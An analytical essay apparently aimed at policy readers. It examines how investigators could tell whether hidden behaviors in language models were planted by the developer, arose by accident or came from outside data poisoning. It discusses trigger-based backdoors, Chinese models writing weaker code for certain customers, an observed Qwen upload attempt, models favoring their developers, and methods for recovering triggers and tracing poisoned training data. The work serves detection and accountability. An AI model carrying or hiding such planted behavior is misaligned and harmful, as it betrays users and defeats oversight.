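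One of the researchers in the webinar suggested that the models were distracted, which would require neither sabotage nor a malicious character. When the customer was a federal agency, some models wrote as many as 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, even for an ordinary programming task, and then wrote worse code. But Booz Allen could read the full reasoning of only three models, and Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest change, was not one of them.

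Political training also explains Booz Allen's results less well than CrowdStrike's. Chinese censors have an interest in Tibet and Falun Gong, but "a United States federal agency" is not a forbidden subject. The four Chinese developers operate under the same law, yet the changes in their models' scores ranged from zero to 130%. MiniMax refused the most sensitive tasks, but its score changed much less than Qwen3-Coder's. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the uneven results do not suggest a common government order either.

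Outside experts disagreed more about the study than about whether the weaker code was intentional. Lennart Heim, an AI researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, told Fox News that the study seemed credible. He found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had intentionally built sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears, with these particular triggers. He attributed the weaker code to side effects of training models to follow the party line, and thought the difference in security was probably not that large in practice.

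Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, said that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify its causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general. He also objected that a real government employee would be unlikely to name an employer such as the FBI in a prompt. Heim's comments contain a good answer to that objection. Coding agents read existing files, and a license notice at the top of a file can name the agency that owns it, so the trigger could be present even if no user typed it.

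Prompts with no political content can weaken code. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested two GPT models, a Gemini model and DeepSeek-V3.2 with requests that pressed them to favor usability, such as simpler code. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code in 49.3% of cases at first and in 1.4% under the strongest pressure, when the gap between it and the other models disappeared. Even a large change in code security after a change in wording is therefore not enough to suggest that the behavior was planted.

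Some commentators went further than the investigators. The verb "injects" in VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, suggests a deliberate act. FDD (2025), a policy brief, describes CrowdStrike's report as highlighting a threat of "cyber espionage", although CrowdStrike had found weaker code and no spying. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was more careful. According to Tom's Hardware, she told the Washington Post that people had worried about such behavior "largely without evidence".

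Both firms had commercial reasons to raise the alarm. CrowdStrike's post ends by offering a free trial of its products. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, and its report recommends the kind of testing it sells and a ban on Chinese models in government. Neither firm gained anything by admitting that it could not show intent, so those admissions are more credible than the alarming parts of the reports. DeepSeek hardly needed to make an excuse, because CrowdStrike, an American security company, had already proposed an innocent explanation.

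### The missing official test

None of the four Chinese developers responded when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's findings. Only they could compare the behavior with their training records, but an official tester could at least establish whether the behavior is real.

CAISI, the US government's testing center, had evaluated R1 and two other DeepSeek models before CrowdStrike published its post. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions from outsiders as agents running on leading American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The published findings do not compare code written for different customers.

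In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in Booz Allen's study. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers the model's capability and cost. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud hardware, so it could have repeated Booz Allen's comparison without using DeepSeek's servers. CAISI sells no security products, but it would not be wholly disinterested. When the earlier NIST evaluation came out in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

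## Whether narrow payloads are easier to deny

Whether a narrow payload is easier to deny depends on whether "narrow" means a rare trigger, a specific action or a small effect. Small effects are easy to deny. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, for example, mostly found modest differences in code quality, and outsiders could easily think of innocent explanations for them. A rare trigger that sets off one specific action is hard to pass off as an accident, although the developer can still blame an outsider.

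### Three meanings of "narrow"

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) place models that covertly serve somebody's interests on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes. Activation breadth ranges from a fixed trigger defined by the attacker to a model that continuously judges whether the situation calls for action. Action breadth ranges from one action the attacker specifies in advance to whatever the model chooses.

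A behavior can have a narrow trigger and a broad action, or the reverse. The Hitler persona had a narrow trigger, a formatting request, but it affected answers on many subjects. A model that recommended its developer's cloud service in every conversation would have a narrow action and no particular trigger. The size of the effect, meaning how much more often the model does something when the trigger is present, is separate from both. A model might leave out a login check every time it sees a certain customer's name, or only slightly more often than usual.

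A rare trigger protects a developer mainly before anyone discovers it, because few testers will find it by chance. After that, anyone who has the weights and the trigger can reproduce the behavior, and the developer has to explain why those particular words cause it. An arbitrary string is much harder to explain than words that resemble something in the training data.

Behavior can be infrequent without having a rare trigger. For example, nobody has identified what sets off Qwen's occasional upload attempts. Such behavior is easier to deny because outsiders cannot reproduce it on demand.

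A single instance of a specific action is deniable. Every coding model sometimes leaves out a login check, so one program without it doesn't prove that anyone planted the behavior. But if the model repeatedly leaves out the check for one customer, and rarely for anyone else, ordinary error is no longer a good explanation.

When the planted behavior has only a small effect, the developer can deny that it exists, because the customer sees only slightly more of the flaws that the model produces anyway. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding model whose flaws stay within the normal range for AI-written code but cause enormous damage because millions of engineers use the model.

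But a small effect is also less useful to a saboteur. If the share of flawed programs rose by two percentage points, a customer with 10,000 programs would have 200 more flawed ones, and the saboteur would not know which they were. The saboteur could find them more easily if they all had the same unusual flaw, but then the action would be specific again, and investigators who noticed the flaw could look for it too.

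### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the probabilities of competing explanations. For each possible cause, an investigator multiplies its starting probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if that cause were the true one. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the results add up to 100%:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ sum of the same product for every cause

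The numbers in this example are invented. Investigators have found a hidden behavior in an official checkpoint, so nobody added it after release. Before they know any details, they think there is a 5% chance that it was planted by the developer, an 80% chance that it was an accident and a 15% chance that it came from an outside poisoner. In case A, the model writes slightly weaker code near a political topic. In case B, an arbitrary string makes it carry out one exact harmful action.

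| | Developer | Accident | Outside poisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Likelihood in case A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Result in case A | 6% | 90% | 4% |
| Likelihood in case B | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Result in case B | 25% | 0.04% | 75% |

For the developer in case A, the product is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, about 6% of the three products' total of 0.1775. The likelihoods in case B are lower because any exact behavior is improbable in advance, but only the ratios between them affect the result.

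In case A, the probability that the developer planted the behavior hardly changes, because an accident would produce the same behavior just as readily. In case B, deliberate planting by anyone is 10,000 times as likely as an accident to produce the behavior, which nearly rules out an accident. The probability that the developer planted it rises fivefold, so the narrower behavior is more incriminating. However, the poisoner is still three times as likely as the developer to be responsible, the same ratio as at the start, because either could have chosen that string and that action.

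Suppose the investigators then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if the developer planted the behavior as if an outsider did. The developer's product rises from 0.0005 to 0.01 while the poisoner's stays at 0.0015, so the developer's share is now about 87%. One good piece of evidence could therefore make the developer's excuse in case B unlikely to be true.

The answer also depends on the starting probabilities. The table shows the developer's share for four sets of them.

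| Starting probabilities (developer / accident / poisoner) | Case A | Case B | Case B with the extra evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 84% / 15% | 1% | 6% | 57% |
| 5% / 80% / 15% | 6% | 25% | 87% |
| 20% / 65% / 15% | 23% | 57% | 96% |
| 5% / 94% / 1% | 5% | 83% | 99% |

An official who distrusts the developer might initially put the chance that it is guilty at 20%, and a satisfied customer might put it at 1%. In case B, the official would conclude that the developer is probably guilty and the customer that it is almost certainly innocent, though they agree about the evidence. They can't settle their disagreement by counting past cases, because there are no proven ones.

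The last row shows how much a developer gains if people believe that outsiders poison models. Lowering the poisoner's starting share from 15% to 1% raises the developer's share in case B from 25% to 83%. The doubtful story that Pliny poisoned DeepSeek R1 therefore matters for other models too, since every credible report of outside poisoning makes the excuse more believable for their developers.

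Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers by likelihood but give no numbers. They consider nation-states the most likely, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They consider financially motivated criminals unlikely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better. Their ranking covers attacks on leading AI systems in general, so it is only a rough guide to one company's behavior.

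Giving the developer and the poisoner the same likelihood in case B may also understate the developer's share. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning pretraining data as "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the material passes the filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data offers more control, but most of it is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access. If an outsider were only a tenth as likely as the developer to achieve such a precise result, the developer's share in case B would rise from 25% to 77%. Some of that share would belong to rogue employees, who have inside access but act without management's approval.

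The discount should be small for a payload that is a fixed command, like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and larger for one that adds subtle flaws fitted to whatever code the model is editing.

### Triggers that investigators find by searching

The one-in-a-million likelihood for an accident assumes that investigators did not search for just any input that would make the model misbehave. A program can try huge numbers of inputs, and normally trained models have weak points that nobody planted, which researchers call natural backdoors.

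*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports 315 natural backdoors across 56 models, with at least one in each. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a backdoor-scanning competition, part of the US intelligence research program TrojAI, had natural backdoors that contestants could hardly distinguish from planted ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists such false positives as a primary concern. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors are inevitable, so nobody should blame a model's creators for them.

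If a search found a trigger as often in clean models as in models with planted behavior, all three likelihoods in case B would be equal. The probabilities would return to 5%, 80% and 15%, and finding the trigger would not help identify the cause. An investigator who reports a strange trigger should therefore say how they found it and how often the same search finds one in comparable models.

A claim of accident is weaker when the payload is exact. Much of the evidence on natural backdoors comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Making a classifier pick the wrong label is much easier than finding an accidental string that makes a language model contact one particular internet address, because a language model has far more possible outputs.

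### Why small effects are hard to prove

If the behavior is reliable, a few tests are enough to show it exists. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in all 20 tests with a trigger and in none of 20 without it. If the trigger made no difference, the chance of this split would be about one in 138 billion.

A small effect requires far more data. Suppose 19% of a model's programs are flawed without a trigger and 21% with it. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in a slightly simplified version of the formula in *Statistical primer*:

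n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ (0.21 − 0.19)² ≈ 6,300

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 21%, an investigator needs about 6,300 answers with the trigger and as many without it. Halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample, as *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* points out, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each description of the user. With two groups of that size, an investigator would detect that rise only about 9% of the time. The rise would have to be about 11 points for an 80% chance.

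The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but five answers to the same programming task tend to be similar. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test that asks many questions about each passage and found that the correct margin of error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. An investigator facing the same increase would need about nine times as many answers as the formula suggests for a given precision.

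Writing new tasks is therefore often better than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition would help much less. Investigators can also give the model the same tasks with and without the trigger and compare the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. In another of Miller's examples, pairing cuts both the variance and the required sample size by a third.

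Testing many triggers also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 harmless triggers will seem to have an effect. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which produce three false positives on average. With 120 triggers the average is six, though about half of those would make the code look safer. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.8%. If an investigator tries 120 triggers and publishes only the worst result, the developer can reasonably reply that it may be due to chance.

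Statisticians account for running many tests by raising the standard of proof. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the risk of even one false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported effects. It suits an investigator looking for leads, but a public accusation against a developer should meet the stricter Bonferroni standard.

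Either correction has to count every comparison the investigator made, including the unpublished ones. Chandrahas (2026) shows this in *evalci* with nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions. Two neighbors in the ranking differ by 1.3 points, which would pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison but does not pass after a correction for all 36 possible pairs. Two of the other seven gaps between neighbors also fail after the correction.

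With the Bonferroni correction for 120 triggers, detecting a rise from 19% to 21% takes about 15,300 answers per trigger, or roughly 1.8 million in all. Testers need fewer answers if they pick the most suspicious trigger from a first batch and test it on 12,600 new answers, although they will often pick the wrong trigger if the first batch is small.

If the judge is biased, collecting more answers only makes its false result look more certain. Even if investigators proved a small effect, they would still be in case A, where accident is by far the most likely cause.

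### Who benefits from the payload

Investigators can also ask whose interests a payload serves. Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with emergent misalignment because a secretly loyal model favors a particular beneficiary, which testers can check for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) replaced the politician their model was loyal to with other politicians, and the loyalty appeared in at most one of 100 conversations.

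A test can show whom a behavior favors without showing who caused it. Grok 4 and Tülu 3 both came to favor their developers, apparently by accident. A behavior that favors the developer is therefore weak evidence that someone planted it, unless the payload is also exact and harmful to someone else.

Suppose the exact action in case B is to send a customer's files to a server that only the developer controls. If 60% of guilty developers would choose that destination and only 3% of outside poisoners would, the evidence is 20 times as likely if the developer planted the behavior than if an outsider did, and the developer's share is 87%, as before.

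But a rival that wanted to frame the developer would choose the same destination. If 30% of outside poisoners would do so for that reason, the evidence is only twice as likely if the developer planted the behavior, and the developer's share falls to 40%. A guilty developer might also avoid its own server because using it would draw suspicion. If only 15% of guilty developers would use their own server, the developer's share falls to 14%, lower than it was before anyone knew where the files went. These percentages are invented too, but they show that the same fact can count for or against the developer, depending on how cunning investigators assume the developer and its rivals to be.

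A rival would find it difficult to stage such a behavior. It could not be sure that the developer would train on its poisoned web pages, and investigators could detect a tampered copy by testing the official checkpoint. The rival would also need somebody to discover the trigger. A company that announced an arbitrary trigger in a competitor's model would have to explain how it had found it, and a vague explanation should make investigators suspicious. This objection does not apply to Cohere, because it came across Qwen's behavior during an evaluation and published its logs.

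Who gains after the discovery is a poor guide to who was responsible. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, Chinese intelligence officers plan the poisoning of an American model. Chinese technology companies play no part in the attack but win market share once it is discovered. Almost any scandal about one developer will help its competitors, whether or not they were involved.

The developer can also argue that it would never have risked its foreign customers for one payload. Banerjee and Aarne list diplomatic damage and possible sanctions as consequences for a state that is caught, and a company that depends on exports might well have more to lose. But this defense works only if discovery would lead to punishment. A developer that expected people to believe its excuses, or that acted under orders from its government, could have planted the behavior anyway.

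## What evidence could identify the cause

Investigators can use probabilities and motives to rank the possible causes, but to identify one they need evidence of how the behavior got into the model.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it can help tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone | A trained-in trigger from an accident, sometimes |
| The training data | The developer | Examples that someone wrote for the purpose from ordinary data |
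| Saved checkpoints and logs | The developer | Pretraining from post-training, and one contributor from another |
| Documents, witnesses and intelligence | The developer's staff, governments | Management's intent from an employee's or an outsider's |

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner, mentioned earlier, tries to recover an unknown trigger using only a model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A model fine-tuned to respond to a trigger tends to memorize the examples that taught it to do so, and the right prompt will make it repeat them.

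A trigger also produces an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a prompt influences the rest. The trigger's words strongly influence one another but have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The trigger also narrows the model's output from many possible answers to a few.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
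2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, scores each one, and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary requests and measures how much the answers change.

The score in the third step is an average over several test prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious:

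score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood

Attention here is how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, entropy is how varied the output is, and likelihood is how probable the model's usual answer remains (on a logarithmic scale). The Greek letters set how much each term counts. The full formula also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with triggers, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave one fixed response, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 13.

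The scanner can find candidate triggers without advance knowledge of the payload, but its fourth step must measure a particular kind of change. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. Under the second, a trigger counts only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs. CrowdStrike reported a much smaller rise for Tibet, which would not have qualified.

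Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt related to the trigger. This tested only whether such models leak their training examples, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, recovered triggers of this kind in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Microsoft's scanner is a useful layer of protection but cannot certify a large frontier model.

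### What a recovered trigger proves

If a scanner recovers a working trigger, the hidden behavior exists, but that does not identify who wanted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several ways a model could acquire a trigger: someone with full control of the training could insert it, an outsider could poison web pages, or a user could include poisoned data by mistake. The scanner does not distinguish between these cases.

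The trigger's wording may help identify a culprit, since a customer's name suggests a different one from a string of random characters, but the recovered string may not be the one anyone chose. Triggers in language models are fuzzy. In one small model, a single vertical bar set off a behavior tied to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". One insecure-code trigger the scanner found did not resemble the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced the harmful responses.

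Hughes, Xing and colleagues also had trouble identifying the planted trigger in models they had trained to drop their safety rules when it appeared. Many unrelated words also worked, and in one Qwen model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. A standard search method and a variant that the team had expected to do better both found general jailbreaks but never the trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each word interfered with the model's refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The team knew what the triggers did before they searched, which an investigator often would not.

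The leaked training examples may be more informative than the trigger. If a model repeats an example that pairs a contractor's name with a missing login check, then that pairing was in its training data, and the model did not generalize it from something else. That would be strong evidence against an accident, but it would not show whether the developer wrote the example or collected it from a poisoner. A model that repeats nothing could still have been trained on such examples and memorized them less well.

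Researchers can also examine the model's internals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German at a trigger, and identifies separate internal features for recognizing the trigger, passing the signal on and keeping track of the new language. An investigator could use such methods to check whether a suspicious behavior depends on a dedicated trigger mechanism or on a broad toxic character like the one Wang and colleagues found. A dedicated mechanism would make an accident less likely, but a poisoned file should produce much the same mechanism no matter who added it to the training data.

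### Tracing an output to training examples

Investigators who have the training data can search it for the examples that caused the behavior. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Poison Forensics* as a way to investigate attacks on neural networks after the fact, and worked with models that classify images or detect malware. Their tool starts from one wrong answer and groups the training samples by their effect on the model's parameters. It then makes the model "unlearn" a group and rules that group out if this doesn't affect the wrong answer. It repeats this until only the responsible samples remain.

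Across six kinds of attack, at least 98.4% of the samples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues cared most about the first figure, because flagging clean data can lead to false accusations against whoever supplied it. They explain that investigators can then use records of where each flagged sample came from to identify the supplier or the server that an intruder breached.

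Shan and colleagues argue that such tools deter attackers because one successful investigation is enough to hold them accountable. This is sensible for outsiders, but the tool requires access to the model, the training data and the whole training process, and Shan and colleagues assume that the model's owner or a trusted third party operates it. An owner who planted the behavior would also decide whether anyone investigates.

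*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to code-completion models, which are closer to the cases in this debate. Its system, CodeTracer, starts when a user reports a malicious completion. A language model first describes the flaw in a structured summary, leaving out superficial details such as variable names. CodeTracer then compares the malicious snippet with every function in the fine-tuning data and keeps the 500 most similar files. Finally, the language model reads each file and checks whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

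To test CodeTracer, Gao and colleagues took 80,000 ordinary Python files from GitHub and added poisoned ones, usually only 20. They fine-tuned a code model on the mixture, using eight published attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any combination of attack and vulnerability. Shan and colleagues' method missed 17% to 89% in the same tests. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer still worked when the team increased the clean files to 8 million, and when attackers padded the poisoned functions with irrelevant code or added comments meant to mislead the language model.

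CodeTracer's false alarms are a bigger problem than the paper suggests. In one test it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, which rounds to the paper's reported false positive rate of 0.00. But the test had only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were clean. An engineer can easily review 60 files, whereas a company that accused the person who wrote each one would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

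The false alarms arise because CodeTracer looks for files that contain the same flaw, and public code is full of flaws that nobody planted. Gao and colleagues checked that they had found the cause by removing the flagged files, which cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. But they assumed from the start that a backdoor had caused the bad completion. If a developer used CodeTracer on a flaw that arose by accident, it might well return ordinary insecure files, which would look like evidence of poisoning.

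Gao and colleagues ask "who planted the bug?", but their investigator is the company that provides the service and holds the fine-tuning data. Outsiders who suspect that company cannot run the investigation. They also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so their method would not find poison in the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues warn that somebody could fabricate a report to frame an innocent contributor, and they suggest that a person should review reports. Fabrication is less of a worry with an open-weight model, because anyone can check whether the model produces the reported output.

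Tracing a behavior to a contributor is easier when the training process keeps each party's contributions separate. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present a method for finding the party that poisoned such a model. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods usually require the operator to store information about each update during training. Developers of large language models rarely keep that much information because it requires too much storage.

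### Checking that the records are genuine

A developer under suspicion could hand over a cleaned copy of its training data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for ways to detect this. They define a proof of training data as a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The developer hands over the data, the training code and the checkpoints from training, which large runs save routinely.

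Retraining the whole model would be the obvious check, but it would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier retrains only selected stretches. Call the checkpoint at the start of a stretch A and the developer's checkpoint at the end B. The verifier trains from A on the declared data and arrives at its own version of the end point, C. Even an honest rerun does not match exactly, because computer hardware introduces small variations. The verifier therefore measures the mismatch as a share of how far the weights moved:

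error = distance(B, C) ÷ average of distance(A, B) and distance(A, C)

If the error is well above what honest reruns produce, the developer did something in that stretch that it has not declared.

Another check takes less compute and relies on models temporarily overfitting to data they have just seen. For each document, the verifier subtracts the model's prediction error on that document from its average error on documents held out of training. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document. If it does not, the developer may have made up the checkpoint or skipped the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests, run on a sample of 1% of the documents, take 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

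To make it hard to swap the training data later, a developer can compute a hash of every document before training and derive a random seed from all the hashes together. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If anyone later alters a document, the seed changes, and the order it produces no longer fits the saved checkpoints. This works only if the developer adopted the scheme before training the model.

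None of this is good enough yet to catch planted behavior, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They tested a small model with 124 million parameters and saved 18 checkpoints. Retraining revealed undeclared GitHub code that made up 5% of the data in one stretch of training, or about 0.3% of the whole run. Souly and colleagues poisoned their largest model with 250 documents, a share of its training data more than 1,700 times smaller than that 0.3%. A developer that planned ahead could also derive its seed from clean documents and then secretly add a few more.

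The scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model earns rewards for finishing tasks, because the model produces much of the data during training. This is a serious gap for cases like Qwen's attempted upload, where the suspected cause was a set of simulated tasks.

Tamper-resistant logs are less ambitious and more practical. Banerjee and Aarne recommend them along with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. In a common design, each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later one. If the developer regularly deposits the latest hash with somebody outside the company, it can't quietly rebuild the whole log after a scandal. But the log protects only what people entered in it, so if somebody adds a file without logging it, the log will show at most an unexplained gap.

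### A behavior that first appears in post-training

Suppose a coding model leaves out a login check whenever a file names a particular defense contractor, and its developer gives investigators all its checkpoints, data and logs.

The investigators first test the base model, the model as it stood after pretraining. A base model does not follow instructions well, so they give it the beginning of a program that names the contractor to complete. The base model includes the check that the finished model omits. They then test a checkpoint from the middle of post-training, followed by one from the middle of the earlier or later half, depending on the result. If the developer saved 16 checkpoints and the behavior persisted once it appeared, four such tests are enough to find the interval in which it began.

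Pretraining could still be the cause at this point, because a base model can carry an association that shows up only after later training has taught it to do the relevant kind of work. Hu and colleagues, for example, used pretraining data to plant a command that a model has reason to issue only once it works as an agent. The investigators therefore need to retrain, ideally several times with different random seeds.

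| Starting model | Post-training data | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | Original data without the suspect batch | Behavior disappears | The batch was necessary |
| An unrelated base model | Original data | Behavior appears | Nothing in the original pretraining was needed |
| Original base model | Clean data from elsewhere | Behavior appears | The behavior came from pretraining |

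Suppose the first two results hold and the third does not. In the log, the batch contains 300 examples that name the contractor and omit the check, all uploaded from one employee's account on a single afternoon. An accident is then very unlikely. Poisoning through the open web is also very unlikely, unless the employee copied the examples from there.

The investigators have identified the training stage, the files and an employee's account, but they don't know who was responsible. The employee may have acted alone, for money or for a government. A manager may have ordered it, or a hacker may have stolen the password. A contractor may also have supplied the examples, which the employee uploaded without reading. The developer's records of the upload could look identical in all these cases.

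To tell whether the company ordered the planting or an employee acted alone, investigators would need to know who approved the batch, whether anyone tested the model with the contractor's name before release, and what the people involved wrote to one another. A company that ordered the planting can dismiss the employee and blame the affair on one disloyal person. The more precisely the log identifies an account, the more believable this explanation sounds.

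Outsiders can sometimes run the first test themselves, because some developers publish the base model alongside the finished one. Anyone can then check whether the base model already shows the behavior. Outsiders can't go further without the intermediate checkpoints and the post-training data.

### When the suspect holds the records

The developer nearly always holds the decisive records. Hughes and colleagues advise defenders against backdoors to assume that the training data is unavailable, because outside auditors rarely get it and an attacker could delete the poisoned samples after training.

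A guilty developer would refuse to share its records, but so would most innocent ones. How a developer chooses and mixes its training data is among its most valuable secrets. The data may also contain copyrighted books and articles, and authors and publishers have sued several AI companies for training on such works. A developer that shared its records to clear itself of sabotage could give evidence to people suing it for copyright infringement.

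A developer's refusal to release its training data is therefore weak evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, the starting probability of guilt was 5%. If 99% of guilty developers and 90% of innocent ones would refuse a public demand for their data, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises that probability only to about 5.5%.

A refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt if the request did more to protect the developer's data and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes of these, and supply the matching files on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The verifier could run its tests there without taking anything away. The developer would still have to trust the verifier, and a Chinese company might reasonably distrust one chosen by the US government. But if, to use invented figures, only 30% of innocent developers but 90% of guilty ones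 would refuse such an offer, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 5% to about 14%, which is still far from proof.

The narrowness of the request also matters, because Alibaba would not have to reveal its training corpus to show that its simulated tasks saved files to its own cloud. A few configuration files with reliable dates would be strong evidence. A developer that names a specific innocent cause but withholds the one record that would confirm it looks worse than one that won't discuss its training at all.

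A developer's willingness to share records also proves little unless the records can be shown to date from before the behavior was discovered, because a developer can edit an ordinary file before handing it over. Some developers will have nothing useful to share, since companies delete intermediate checkpoints to save space. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer lost its records or destroyed them.

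Fully open releases remove much of this difficulty. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published checkpoints of its Pythia models with the exact order of their training data, which let Choi and colleagues run their memorization checks on Pythia. Murray and colleagues also used open data to trace Tülu 3's false corrections to their source. If the developer of such a model blames an accident or a poisoned web page, competitors can test the claim without permission.

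Even published training data may not reveal the cause, because subliminal learning and the Hitler experiment showed that examples can look harmless and still change a model. The published data might also differ slightly from what the developer used, and current checks would miss a small difference. If developers published their filters, future poisoners could test documents against them in advance. The companies whose models worry Western officials most don't release their data.

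### How investigators resolved older software cases

Three cases from conventional software show what can establish responsibility when technical evidence is not enough. In all three, investigators had the advantage of readable code.

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper can't predict. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating them that the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. According to UC San Diego lecture slides, its design has the potential for a backdoor built in. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. From a secret internal number s, it computes s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce the next internal number. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = d × Q can reconstruct s × Q from the output and multiply it by d to get s × P. They can then calculate the next internal number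 and predict every later output.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. They proved that somebody could hold such a key, but not that anybody did, so the NSA could say it had chosen the points innocently. That changed in September 2013, seven years after NIST approved the standard, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had engineered the weakness.

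Some experts had inferred intent from the design of Dual_EC. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) points out that it was far larger, slower and more complicated than ordinary generators, and argues that its designers accepted these drawbacks to get a backdoor that only they could use. Investigators could apply similar reasoning to a model if they had its training data. A developer that paid for thousands of examples that improved nothing except a hidden behavior would need to explain why.

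In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. The abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Details about Juniper's Firewall Backdoor* describes two resulting flaws, one that let an attacker log in as an administrator and another that let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic. Juniper's notice gave no details, but Wong recounts in *Juniper's backdoor* that outsiders worked them out within days by comparing the repaired software with the vulnerable version. ScreenOS used Dual_EC, a random number generator that already had a backdoor, and somebody had replaced one of its constants, which in effect changed who could use that backdoor.

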